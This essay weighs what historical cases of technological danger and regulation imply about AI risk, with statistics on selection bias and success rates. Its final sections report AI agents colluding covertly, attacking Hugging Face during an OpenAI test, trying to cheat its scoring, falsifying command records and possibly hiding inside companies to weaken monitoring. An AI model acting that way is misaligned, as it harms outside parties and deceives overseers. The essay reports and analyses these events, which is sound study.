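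Yudkowsky and Soares write that history is "full of" examples of people ignoring catastrophic risks. That sounds like a claim about frequency, and reading about disasters is a bad way to check it. Suppose engineers raise 1,000 warnings, of which 10 are true, and managers dismiss 90% of both the true and the false ones. Nine disasters follow, and investigators find an ignored warning behind every one. Nobody investigates the 891 dismissed warnings that were false, so nobody notices that 99% of the dismissals were correct. The managers could still be reckless, because one Chernobyl does far more than enough harm to justify checking a hundred false warnings.

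The book also uses Chernobyl as an engineering example. *Book Review*, a mostly favourable essay on LessWrong, lists the features that Yudkowsky and Soares think make a system hard to control: fast processes, narrow margins, feedback loops and complications. Chernobyl's reactor had all of these. When its cooling water boiled away, the nuclear reaction sped up and boiled more water. The control rods' graphite tips briefly increased the reaction as they went in, so the emergency shutdown made things worse.

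Physicists don't need to count other reactors to explain how a feedback loop destroyed the one at Chernobyl, so the accident can illustrate the danger of such loops even if it isn't typical. It would be misleading as evidence of how often reactors have severe accidents, since the world's nuclear power stations have run for about 20,000 reactor-years with two accidents of the highest severity. Feedback loops also don't always lead to disaster. The F-16 fighter is unstable by design, and its computers keep it in the air by correcting its flight many times a second. Chernobyl therefore doesn't show whether people could control the feedback loops in AI.

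Yudkowsky and Soares also compare building a superintelligence to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs. The comparison illustrates why some things have to work the first time, although engineers can sometimes fix a probe's problems remotely. In 2024 they worked around a broken memory chip on Voyager 1 from about 24 billion km away. This was possible because the probe still obeyed commands, which Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence not to do. Their example of leaded petrol illustrates how people carry on with something harmful while they wait for definitive proof.

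Ethics Unwrapped quotes them as saying that it is "normal" for scientists to be too optimistic in a field's early days. Checking this general claim would require a sample of young sciences that included those where early predictions were too pessimistic, such as aviation. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903.

The forecast in *If Anyone Builds It* doesn't rest mainly on precedents. In an online supplement, *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that analogies "only apply in narrow ways". They give ten reasons why superintelligence would be harder to manage than nuclear weapons, including that bombs don't copy themselves or make plans. They also concede that AI could be easier to engineer than a nuclear power station in one respect, because people who understood what they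 were doing could choose how an AI thinks, whereas nobody can choose the physics of a reactor. Since a list of disasters adds little to their main argument, accusing them of survivorship bias does little to weaken it.

Like Erik Hoel, Yudkowsky and Soares use historical successes only to show that collective action is possible. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their book ends by citing the Cold War and the ozone layer as crises that people handled.

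### Orangutans

AI Frontiers also describes the book's comparison with orangutans. Most people wish orangutans no harm, but humans still clear their forests for land. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could destroy humanity in the same way, without malice.

One species harmed without malice is enough to show that harm doesn't require malice, so the illustration holds even if many other species have benefited from humans. There are well over a billion cattle, for example, and people have brought humpback whales back from near extinction. Someone who claimed that a more intelligent species *usually* wipes out the others would need to count the species humans have spared as well as those they have wiped out, and decide whether the life of a farmed cow is a good outcome.

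### Tobacco and oil in the California report

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three experts to help the state decide how to govern AI. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), draws lessons from tobacco and oil companies, which studied the harm their products did but told the public something different from what they found.

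The oil industry's trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, commissioned a report in 1968 that linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. In 1980 an engineer told its climate task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later the institute published a booklet that played down the risk and promoted the growth of fossil fuels.

Bommasani and colleagues use the two industries to illustrate how a company can know more than the government about a danger and have a reason to hide it. They say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies have the same motives or will follow the same path. AI companies do know more than anyone else about their own models, but they have also published some alarming findings, which tobacco companies avoided doing. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that its models were close to being able to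 help novices create known biological threats.

Bommasani and colleagues chose their main cases by looking for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, which excludes any danger that regulation could not have affected. They balance these failures with brief accounts of three successes: pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts. This is fairer than listing only disasters, but the rules helped in all three successes. The report has no detailed case of a rule that did more harm than good, such as the American nuclear safety rules that AI Impacts calls a grave mistake, or of a technology that turned out fine without special rules. Its cases can therefore suggest how to regulate AI, but not how often early regulation does more good than harm.

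Sorted by use, the pessimists' examples look like this:

| Example | What it is meant to show | Type of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Denial at Chernobyl and on the Titanic | People can refuse to believe in a disaster that has begun | Possibility |
| "History is full of" ignored risks | People often ignore catastrophic risks | Rate |
| Chernobyl's reactor | Fast feedback makes a system hard to control | Mechanism |
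| Leaded petrol | People carry on while they wait for proof | Mechanism |
| Young sciences | Early researchers are usually too optimistic | Rate |
| Orangutans | Harm doesn't require malice | Mechanism |
| Tobacco and oil companies | Companies can hide what they know | Mechanism |

### Whether people remember disasters better than successes

Negativity bias is the tendency of bad things to affect people more strongly than good ones. In an experiment published in 2019, Stuart Soroka, Patrick Fournier and Lilach Nir showed news videos to more than 1,100 people in 17 countries and measured their heart rates and sweating. On average, people reacted more strongly to bad news, though individuals varied a good deal. In a 2023 study of about 105,000 headlines from the website Upworthy, Claire Robertson and colleagues found that each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click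 rate by 2.3%.

These experiments measure attention to news, not which dangers people cite decades later, but disasters do seem more likely to be cited. Essays about AI rarely cite the Republic, which, like the Titanic, was a White Star liner. In 1909, three years before the Titanic sank, the Republic was fatally damaged in a collision off Massachusetts. Its radio operator called for help, and rescuers saved nearly everyone.

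Slow failures get much less attention than sudden ones. The economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied American television coverage of about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. They estimated in 2007 that a food shortage had to kill nearly 40,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of appearing on the news.

People can also forget a failure that was once front-page news. When Chicago banned leaded petrol in 1984, the *New York Times* called it the first ban of its kind, although the paper had covered city and state bans in the 1920s. Other failures stay secret. In 1975 a reactor of the Chernobyl type partly melted down near Leningrad, and the Soviet authorities did not share the lessons with operators of similar reactors.

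People probably remember sudden disasters more readily than successes, and successes more readily than slow or hidden failures. When people cite failures more often than successes, the success rate looks too low. This could partly offset the optimists' bias if everyone pooled their examples.

In the earlier example, people managed 40 of 100 dangers. Suppose optimists have an 80% chance of citing each success and a 20% chance of citing each failure, while pessimists have the reverse. If the two groups choose independently, each success has a 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% chance of being left off both lists, and so does each failure. The merged list therefore contains, on average, 84% of each, or about 34 successes and 50 failures, which gives the correct success rate of 40%.

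This works only if the two biases are equal and opposite. It also leaves out cases that both groups miss, such as hidden laboratory accidents.

### Paul Ehrlich's famines

People who think the dangers of AI are exaggerated also favour certain failures, namely failed predictions of doom. In 1968 the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares him with Yudkowsky and quotes another of his predictions, "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come."

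Ehrlich was badly wrong. Famines killed millions of people in the 1970s, not the hundreds of millions he had predicted, and the world's population has more than doubled since his book came out. His defenders can't say that his warning prevented larger famines, because he had predicted that no emergency programme could. Farmers in India and Pakistan were already planting new wheat varieties that the agronomist Norman Borlaug and his colleagues had bred in Mexico. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

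The fairest reading is that Ehrlich's forecast failed but mass hunger was a real danger, which people reduced. Borlaug said in his 1970 Nobel lecture that the new crops had won only a breathing space while population growth continued. As with the millennium bug, an optimist can't count the predicted famine as both a false alarm and a success.

Ehrlich's most famous defeat is also less representative than it seems. In 1980 he bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation. All five became cheaper. But Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski checked every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that he would have won the bet in about 61% of them.

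A prediction of famine is a good test of pessimism in one respect, because people would survive to record a correct one. Cold Button Issues argues in a forum post that failed predictions of the end of the world prove little, since nobody could survive to record a correct one. Several readers dispute this reasoning, and it wouldn't excuse Ehrlich anyway, because the famines he predicted would have left billions of survivors.

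His failure shows that a confident scientist with a large audience can be wrong about doom, but not how often such people are wrong, let alone that Yudkowsky is. Their predictions also rely on entirely different reasoning. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes the comparison more carefully. It argues that so many people have expected technology to destroy civilisation, and have spread the idea in such similar ways, that there must be a common social pattern. If that is right, the popularity of a prediction is weak evidence for it. But Palladium accepts that each prediction has to be judged on its own reasoning.

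False alarms can also do harm. Fear of overpopulation helped to justify India's mass sterilisation campaign of the 1970s, in which officials coerced many poor men into having the operation. HumanProgress warns that holding back AI would kill people whom new drugs could have saved. The potential harm from false alarms is a good reason to want accurate warnings, but it doesn't show which warnings are accurate.

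Neither the Pessimists Archive nor the European Environment Agency's first volume of case studies shows how often warnings prove true. Someone who read only the archive would conclude that nearly all warnings are false, and someone who read only the agency's volume would conclude that nearly all are true.

### A study of 88 alleged false alarms

In 2007 Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner published *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases that people had described as regulation against a danger that wasn't there. They found 88, but judged only four to be genuine.

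One of the four was the American vaccination campaign of 1976, which prepared for a swine flu pandemic that never came. Another was saccharin, an artificial sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats through a process that doesn't occur in humans. The remaining two were restrictions on irradiated food and the response to a maize disease. The other 84 cases included real risks, questions that scientists had not settled, and alleged risks that nobody had regulated.

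This is strong evidence against the lists of needless regulation, since most of their examples did not hold up. But it doesn't mean that only 4 in 88 warnings are false. Suppose campaigners name 88 prisoners as innocent, and a review clears four. Their list is poor, but we still wouldn't know how many of the prisoners they didn't name are innocent, or what share of all prisoners are.

Hansen and colleagues also defined false alarms narrowly. They were studying regulation, so they left out false warnings that governments ignored, which excludes many of the fears on Yann LeCun's list. They also left out unsettled questions, though some may turn out to be false alarms. Tickner was a prominent supporter of precautionary regulation, and other researchers might have sorted the borderline cases differently.

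The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *But Is It True?* (1995), published after his death. He and his students reviewed well-known environmental and health scares and found most of the claims false, unproven or exaggerated. He too chose famous controversies, so his book can't show how often warnings in general are justified.

Part of the disagreement is about risks that are real but tiny. Econlib's encyclopedia entry on risk criticises American regulators for trying to reduce some risks to below one in a million, which is roughly an average person's chance of dying in any given hour. If 1,000 people live near a factory that exposes each to a one-in-a-million risk of death, the expected number of deaths is 0.001. A warning about that factory would be true, but spending millions of dollars to reduce the risk would be a waste. So someone who counts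 false warnings will find fewer mistakes than someone who counts wasteful rules.

### Whether AI safety advocates have cried wolf

At a *New York Times* conference in late 2024, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. The journalist Kevin Roose complained more narrowly that AI safety advocates have a "crying wolf problem" because new models keep coming out without causing a catastrophe.

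Guo's history contains an important error. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires after one killed a repairman in public in 1889. The fear of trains was silly and the fear of wires was reasonable, but neither was a fear of extinction. One of the advocates' defenders looked for people who had expected electricity to end the world and found none. In 2008 some people did fear that a new particle collider would destroy the Earth, but physicists had examined the danger and overwhelmingly rejected it. AI researchers have not reached similar agreement about the danger from AI.

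The same defender answered Roose's complaint by asking on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already proved false. None of the replies met that standard. This was a better test than picking examples, but the sample wasn't fair, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them were probably sympathetic. The standard was also strict enough to exclude vague warnings, which can't be proved false and so deserve no credit for not having been.

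The search turned up some mistakes. In 2023 a non-profit called The Future Society proposed strict rules for AI models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations, although companies had already released models above that limit. People can propose a rule without predicting a disaster, just as they can buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. But when proposed rules soon look excessive, the next warning is easier to dismiss.

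A search limited to AI also leaves out Yudkowsky's earlier record. At about 20, he expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to wipe out humanity by default. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post critical of his forecasts, was originally going to argue that some overconfident belief about technology had guided each stage of his career. Few people who cite failed predictions check how they chose them, but the post acknowledges that its examples for this argument were the ones that "immediately came to mind" and might not represent his main beliefs at each stage.

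Many warnings about AI also can't be scored yet. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can say until 2043 that he was wrong about the timing. The defender who searched for failed predictions accepted an earlier deadline, agreeing that it will be fair to say safety advocates cried wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity exists within about ten years. If such an AI does exist by then, the advocates will have been right about what AI can do, but they could still be wrong about the danger if people keep control of it.

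## What success rate the historical record gives

Optimists and pessimists who argue from history about AI seldom give a number. A few researchers have worked out numbers from the historical record, but none measured the share of technological dangers that people brought under control, which the argument from past successes depends on.

### Estimates from species and inventions

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff collected dozens of reference classes for an AI more capable than humans. The resulting estimates of the chance that such an AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interprets and combines the classes.

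Much of that spread comes from choices that no data can settle. About half of all very large animal species died out soon after humans arrived. That suggests a risk of 50% if AI is to humans as humans were to mammoths. But humans are one of eight living great ape species, and Freitas-Groff knows of no other ape that has wiped out a species. The figure falls to about 6% when averaged over the great apes, and to 0.1% over some 450 primate species.

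The method of averaging matters almost as much. An ordinary weighted average of his estimates for the first 50 years is about 4%, while a geometric average, which gives very small numbers much more influence, is about 0.03%.

Freitas-Groff still thinks the exercise has some value. In reply to Yudkowsky's complaint about "reference class tennis", he says that some classes are more plausible than others, and that a list at least shows which ones a person must rely on to get a high or low estimate. In his list, people who worry most about AI have to rely heavily on what humans did to other animals.

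The class closest to the argument from past successes is earlier inventions. Suppose people have made n inventions that someone at the time could reasonably have feared would wipe out humanity, and none of them did. Freitas-Groff starts from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, a standard way to represent near-total ignorance about a probability. It has the same effect as adding half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary survival to the record. The average estimate of the risk from the next such invention is then

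0.5 / (n + 1) = 1 / (2n + 2)

For n = 10, that is 1/22, or 4.5%. He also gives a high estimate, the risk at which a record with no extinctions would have had only a 1% chance. That is 1 − 0.01^(1/n), or 37% for n = 10.

The result depends on what counts as one invention. He tried three ways of counting for the risk in the first ten years, and his published estimates imply these values of n:

| What he counted | n | Average estimate | High estimate |
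|---|---|---|---|
| Past inventions that would have seemed threatening, judging by the share of emerging technologies that seem so now | about 7.5 | 5.9% | 46% |
| Categories of threatening inventions | 10 | 4.5% | 37% |
| Individual threatening inventions | about 91 | 0.5% | 5% |

Every row covers the same history, and the estimates differ because of decisions such as whether to count the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb as one invention or two.

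The gap between the risk per category and the risk per invention is smaller than it looks, though. If 91 inventions fall into 10 categories, the average category contains about nine. Nine inventions with a risk of 0.5% each have a combined risk of between 4% and 5%, which is close to the figure for a whole category. Anyone who quotes the 0.5% for AI is therefore treating AI as a single invention, when it could just as well be a long series of them.

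A more serious weakness is that the record contains no extinctions, so the imaginary half-extinction supplies the entire numerator. Laplace's rule, which adds a whole imaginary extinction, would give 1/12, or 8.3%, for the same ten categories. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that the estimate depends heavily on the prior. He suggests treating it as an upper bound, because it starts from 50% and ignores everything else people know, including that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. (If Teruji Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow, that survival is legitimate evidence.)

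### Counting catastrophes

Jacob Steinhardt counted catastrophes instead of inventions in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2022). He found 11 since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. Events that kill 10% are roughly a tenth as common. All 11 were wars, famines or epidemics.

Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, notes that none of the many technologies people have developed has caused a catastrophe on this scale. That is true of sudden accidents, but his data came from lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, or over 70 million in a decade, nearly 0.9% of everyone alive. That narrowly misses the threshold, but tobacco would have been missing from his list even if it had passed, because nobody records smoking as an event.

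The list probably omits many older disasters too. The recorded rate jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which should have become rarer as farming improved. Steinhardt thinks better record-keeping explains much of the increase.

He uses the rate only as a starting point. It implies a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity in the next 25 years, and he adds 10 percentage points for AI on other grounds.

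Neither estimate measures how well people manage dangers. Freitas-Groff counts an invention as safe if it didn't kill everyone, so leaded petrol would count as safe, and so would a harmless invention that nobody needed to control. He estimates separately that AI could end up controlling between 5% and 60% of the resources humans have now. A count of extinctions would not include that outcome, however badly it turned out for people.

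Steinhardt's count has the opposite gap, because it includes the disasters that happened but not the ones that people averted. The world would get 11 catastrophes if people averted one of 12 serious dangers, a success rate of 8%, or if they averted 1,089 of 1,100, a success rate of 99%.

Research on treaties comes closer to the right question. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* summarises work by Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties have often failed to achieve their intended outcomes, except in international trade and finance. If so, the Montreal Protocol is an exception among treaties. The success rate across all dangers could be lower, because governments sign treaties only on problems where they can agree on something. It could also be higher, because people control some dangers without a treaty, as they did with the millennium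 bug.

### Nine cases and four success rates

Nine well-documented dangers are enough to show how much the success rate can depend on the scoring rules. They are not a fair sample, because each is useful for illustrating a particular problem. For example, CFCs were unusually easy to control, people hide laboratory accidents, and people disagree about whether Y2K was dangerous. The success rates below are therefore unsuitable as estimates of how often people manage dangers.

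| Danger | Timely control | Eventual control | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaded petrol | No | Yes | Yes |
| Asbestos | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tobacco | No | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory accidents | No | No | Yes |
| Y2K | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Climate change | No | Not yet | No |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Not yet known | Yes, so far | No |
| Antimicrobial resistance | No | Not yet | No |

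Asbestos and tobacco together still kill millions of people a year. They are "resolved" here only in the sense that enough has happened to judge them by both standards.

Counting only clear successes, and either keeping or dropping the three unresolved cases, gives four different rates:

| | All nine cases | Without the three unresolved cases |
|---|---|---|
| Timely control | 2 of 9 (22%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
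| Eventual control | 6 of 9 (67%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |

An optimist could say that people control 83% of dangers and a pessimist could say 22%, even if they agreed on all the historical facts.

Dropping all three unresolved cases from the top row, which gives 33%, is a mistake because climate change and antimicrobial resistance have already failed the strict standard. Dropping only the spread of nuclear weapons gives 2 of 8, or 25%, which is easier to defend.

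The 83% also depends on how one case is scored. Laboratory accidents are the only failure among the six cases, mainly because no worldwide record exists to show that the danger has fallen. American and Canadian laboratories have fairly good records, and someone who thought those were typical would score the case as eventual control, which would raise the rate to 100%.

### How little nine cases can show

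Even if somebody had drawn these nine cases at random, they would leave the true rate very uncertain. A Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit an observed one reasonably well. If the observed rate is s and there are n cases, the usual 95% interval contains every true rate p for which

|s − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Under the strict standard, 2 successes in 9 cases are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 6% to 55%. Under the loose standard, 6 in 9 are compatible with a rate from 35% to 88%. So people may succeed slightly more often than not even by the strict standard, and may fail nearly two-thirds of the time even by the loose one. Dropping cases widens the intervals, and 5 successes in 6 gives a range from 44% to 97%.

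These intervals account only for chance variation in a random sample of independent cases. They do not account for picking famous cases, scoring cases wrongly, or links between cases, such as Midgley's part in both CFCs and leaded petrol. The real uncertainty is larger, by an amount that no formula can calculate.

### Changing two verdicts

CFCs and Y2K are the only two timely successes, and people dispute both.

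The ozone hole appeared before the Montreal Protocol, and the European Environment Agency counted CFCs among the dangers that governments acted on too late. A strict scorer could reasonably agree that the response was late and still count CFCs as a danger that governments eventually controlled.

The dispute over Y2K is about whether it posed much danger. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reported that the agency considered Y2K a possible case of needless precaution to examine in future. If it was a false alarm, it drops off the list, leaving eight cases.

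| | Timely control | Eventual control |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 2 of 9 (22%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| CFCs scored as too late | 1 of 9 (11%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| Y2K removed | 1 of 8 (13%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| Both changes | 0 of 8 (0%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |

Two defensible changes remove every timely success but barely affect the rate of eventual control. A pessimist could then claim that people have never contained a serious technological danger in time, which would be true of the eight cases listed but could easily be false in general, because 0 of 8 is compatible with a true rate of timely success as high as 32%.

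Removing Y2K is easier to justify, because it fails the rule about strong incentives even if the repairs succeeded. The case for removing CFCs is less clear, because people prevented most of the harm CFCs would have done.

### Why the list has to come first

A proper study of the success rate would begin with a list of dangers compiled without regard to how they turned out. A dispute about regulation shows why. The political scientist David Vogel argued in 2012 that America regulated risks more strictly than Europe until about 1990, and that Europe then became the stricter of the two. His evidence came from prominent cases. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (2013), checked the claim against 100 risks chosen at random and found that only 5% had followed that pattern. For a third of the risks, America and Europe had been equally strict all along.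 Wiener and colleagues attributed the different conclusions mainly to how the cases were chosen.

The random sample came from an earlier study, *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005), which is a good model for measuring a success rate. The researchers tried to find every list of risks that scholars had published in Europe or America since 1970. They found 403 lists with nearly 12,000 entries, merged the duplicates, and removed items that weren't risks, such as a friend not appreciating a gift. They then drew 100 at random from the remaining 2,878 risks.

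Hammitt and colleagues listed risks that somebody had worried about or studied, whether or not those risks later did any harm. A study of technological dangers could use the same method but accept only lists published before 1990, whose compilers couldn't have known how most of the cases would end. It would still miss dangers that no scholar had thought to ask about. Hammitt and colleagues also searched only English-language sources.

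A list of treaties would be easier to get. *How environmental treaties contribute to global health governance* presents a database of 2,280 environmental treaties, and none of its inclusion criteria concerns whether a treaty worked. The database would suit a study of how often treaties succeed, but not one of how often people control dangers.

Random sampling gives a minor danger the same weight as a major one, which matters a good deal for AI. Hammitt and colleagues concede that their method would have missed the difference if one side had been stricter about large risks and the other about small ones. Workplace risks were the largest group on their list, at 15%. Global risks made up 2%, and only one was among the 100 risks they drew. A high success rate for ladders and food additives would be weak evidence about dangers to the whole world. A study meant to inform forecasts about AI should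 therefore sample only dangers above a minimum size, or sample the largest dangers separately.

### Rules, coders and disagreements

Researchers also need to write down their rules before they score anything. Hansen and Tickner published theirs for judging the 88 alleged false alarms in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). They accepted a case as a false alarm only if scientists had at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the regulated activity did not pose the suspected risk. To assess that confidence, they consulted reviews by international scientific bodies, then national reviews if there were no recent international ones, and finally individual studies. By these rules, about a third of the cases were real risks and another third were undecided. A critic who thinks the threshold is too demanding can lower it and see how many verdicts change.

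Rules for timely control would need the same precision, including definitions of how many deaths count as large harm, what share of the danger people must remove, and who counts as an informed person giving a warning. The researchers should also state in advance which groups of cases they will compare. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a published plan for a review of what international laws achieve, lists planned comparisons between policy areas and between stronger and weaker methods of enforcement. Without such a plan, researchers may be tempted to try many comparisons and report the most striking.

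At least two people should then score every case separately. Two members of Hammitt's team did this for the 100 risks, using a scale from −1 (America stricter) to +1 (Europe stricter). One coder's scores averaged 0.10 higher than the other's, partly because they treated missing information differently. When they knew the American rules well but could find little about European rules they believed existed, one coder recorded a tie and the other recorded America as stricter.

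That 0.10 gap was larger than the lead Europe had gained over America by 2004, according to the team's final scores. Both coders found a similar trend over time, which is somewhat reassuring. But if only one had done the scoring, nobody would have known how much the level of the scores depended on that person's habits.

Suppose two coders score 100 dangers and agree that people controlled 50 and failed to control 30. They disagree about the other 20, with each coder calling 10 of them successes. Both coders get a success rate of 60%, so they appear to agree perfectly. They should report a range of 50% to 70%, because the rate depends on which coder is right about each of the 20 disputed cases.

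Their 80% agreement is also less impressive than it sounds. Two people who each called 60% of cases successes at random would agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

(0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Publishing the 20 disputed cases would be more useful than publishing the score, since readers could then judge the arguments for themselves.

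Coders can't forget that the ozone treaty worked or that asbestos killed people. To limit the influence of this knowledge, one team could decide which dangers qualify, using only documents from the time of the warning, and another could score what happened afterwards. The first team would still know the famous outcomes, but it would have to justify each decision with evidence that predates them.

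### What it would cost

Hammitt and colleagues' study took about two years. A full-time researcher and six part-time assistants spent the first year listing risks, and two full-time research associates spent the second sorting them and scoring a sample. Even so, they found no information about regulation for 12 of the 100 risks, and scored those as ties. They recorded only what the rules required and didn't try to judge whether the rules worked, because of the "extreme time and effort" involved.

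A study of success has to work out what effects people's actions had, including what would have happened if nobody had acted. Often there would be little existing research to draw on, so for many dangers the researchers would have to do this themselves. *Challenges in assessing the effects of environmental governance systems on conservation outcomes* reports that only 34 of 1,067 articles directly examined a type of governance and also reported what happened to wildlife or people.

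A hundred fairly chosen cases would make the result much more precise. If 22 of them were timely successes, the interval would run from 15% to 31%, compared with 6% to 55% for two successes in nine. More cases wouldn't settle whether timely or eventual control is the right standard, so the researchers would have to publish a rate for each.

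## Whether the record of other technologies carries over to AI

Suppose researchers carried out that study and found that people contain 40% of serious technological dangers in time. Applying that figure to AI would still assume that AI is a danger of the same kind, which Gates accepted in 2023 and now rejects. Anyone can list similarities and differences, so it is more useful to ask what earlier successes depended on and whether the same conditions hold for AI.

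### What earlier successes depended on

| What helped | A case that had it | A case that lacked it | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People could see the harm | Jet engines | Leaded petrol | Often, but agents (AI systems that act on their own) have falsified some records |
| People could correct mistakes and try again | Aircraft | Asbestos that workers had already breathed in | Yes, so far |
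| Few producers | CFCs | Greenhouse gases | Few companies lead, but others catch up within months |
| Affordable substitutes | CFCs | Antibiotics | For many tasks, but not for the most capable models |
| People survived the first failures | Medicines | None that anyone could have recorded | Yes, so far |

Even people who take history seriously disagree about whether AI has few enough producers to control. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger argues that regulators could control AI because the leading models need huge amounts of computing power and only a few companies can do the most advanced work at some stages of the supply chain. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, and that rival countries can match the best systems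 within months. Both can be right, because few companies can build the most advanced model but many can build an equally capable one a little later. Controlling the leading companies might therefore gain only months, whereas the ozone treaty's trade ban permanently discouraged new producers.

Substitutes are also harder to find for AI than they were for CFCs. A replacement gas only had to cool a refrigerator equally well. A business can often replace a risky AI agent with a weaker one or a person, but a weaker model is not enough for the leading companies, which are competing to build the most capable AI. They can, however, run the same model in safer ways. After its agents attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI tested the setup it uses for ChatGPT customers and found that it could make such attacks more than 100 times less likely, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and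 the road ahead* (2026).

### Learning from failures

The Comet was the first jet airliner in passenger service, and two of them broke up in mid-air within three months of each other in 1954. Investigators recovered wreckage from the sea, put another Comet's fuselage in a tank of water, and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked. Aircraft makers everywhere learned much more about designing against metal fatigue as a result. Medicines became safer in a similar way, and Yann LeCun had this process in mind when he compared AI to turbojets.

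Dickinson and Frazier (2025) apply this argument to AI law in Lawfare. They think the best policy comes from experience, and that lawmakers are far more likely to do damage by rushing than by waiting. Their example is AI companions, which people can redesign or restrict after something goes wrong.

Learning from failures requires surviving them. Suppose engineers need k serious failures before they can make a technology safe, and each failure has a chance u of being irreversible for everyone. If the failures are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is

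(1 − u)ᵏ

No airliner crash could have ended civilisation. If each failure of a technology had a 1% chance of doing so, and engineers needed 100 failures to learn how to make it safe, civilisation would have only a 37% chance of surviving them all. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the risk per failure is close to 100% for an AI far smarter than humans. If they are right, engineers would probably not survive the first failure to learn from it.

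Optimists reply that smaller failures will come first. If engineers learned enough from those to need only 10 dangerous failures instead of 100, the chance of surviving them all would rise from 37% to 90%. The odds therefore depend heavily on how early AI's failures become visible and how much people can learn from them about the failures of more capable systems.

### Whether small failures come first

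Narayanan and Kapoor defend the optimists' reply in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations hand over important decisions only after a system has done well at less important ones, so a system that badly misreads instructions should fail while little depends on it.

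The events of July 2026 were a partial test of whether the record of other technologies carries over to AI. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, with some of its usual safeguards off. More than a thousand agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to communicate, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the attacking agents were trying to learn how OpenAI's test was scored so that they could cheat.

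In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that such incidents support their view of AI as a normal technology. They noted that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. But they also conceded that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. That concession weakens the paperclip argument, which assumes that AI can fail safely in a test. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

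There is also a selection effect, because the misbehaviour people know about is what agents failed to hide. The known cases would look clumsy even if other agents had hidden theirs well, so their clumsiness is weak evidence that failures will generally be easy to spot. This doesn't mean that hidden cases exist, but somebody has to look for them.

Ajeya Cotra and two other outside investigators found that about 7% of the agent records they examined contained entries in which an agent pretended to run one command while running another (Cotra, 2026, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). The false entries were aimed at an automatic scorer, and most were fairly obvious. But the same methods could mislead a human reader, and Cotra fears that later agents will hide their actions so well that people may not get another warning this clear. She thinks agents will probably be able to run secretly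 inside an AI company within about six months. Researchers could test that ability under controlled conditions, but they could not count secret operations that went undetected.

*Engineering a Safer World*, an essay on applying safety engineering to AI, describes losing control as an unfolding process more than a single decisive moment. A process gives people several chances to step in, but those chances help only if people notice the early stages. Cotra's scenario is also a process, in which hidden agents first weaken the company's monitoring and then gain influence as staff hand over more work.

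### The case for treating AI like other technologies

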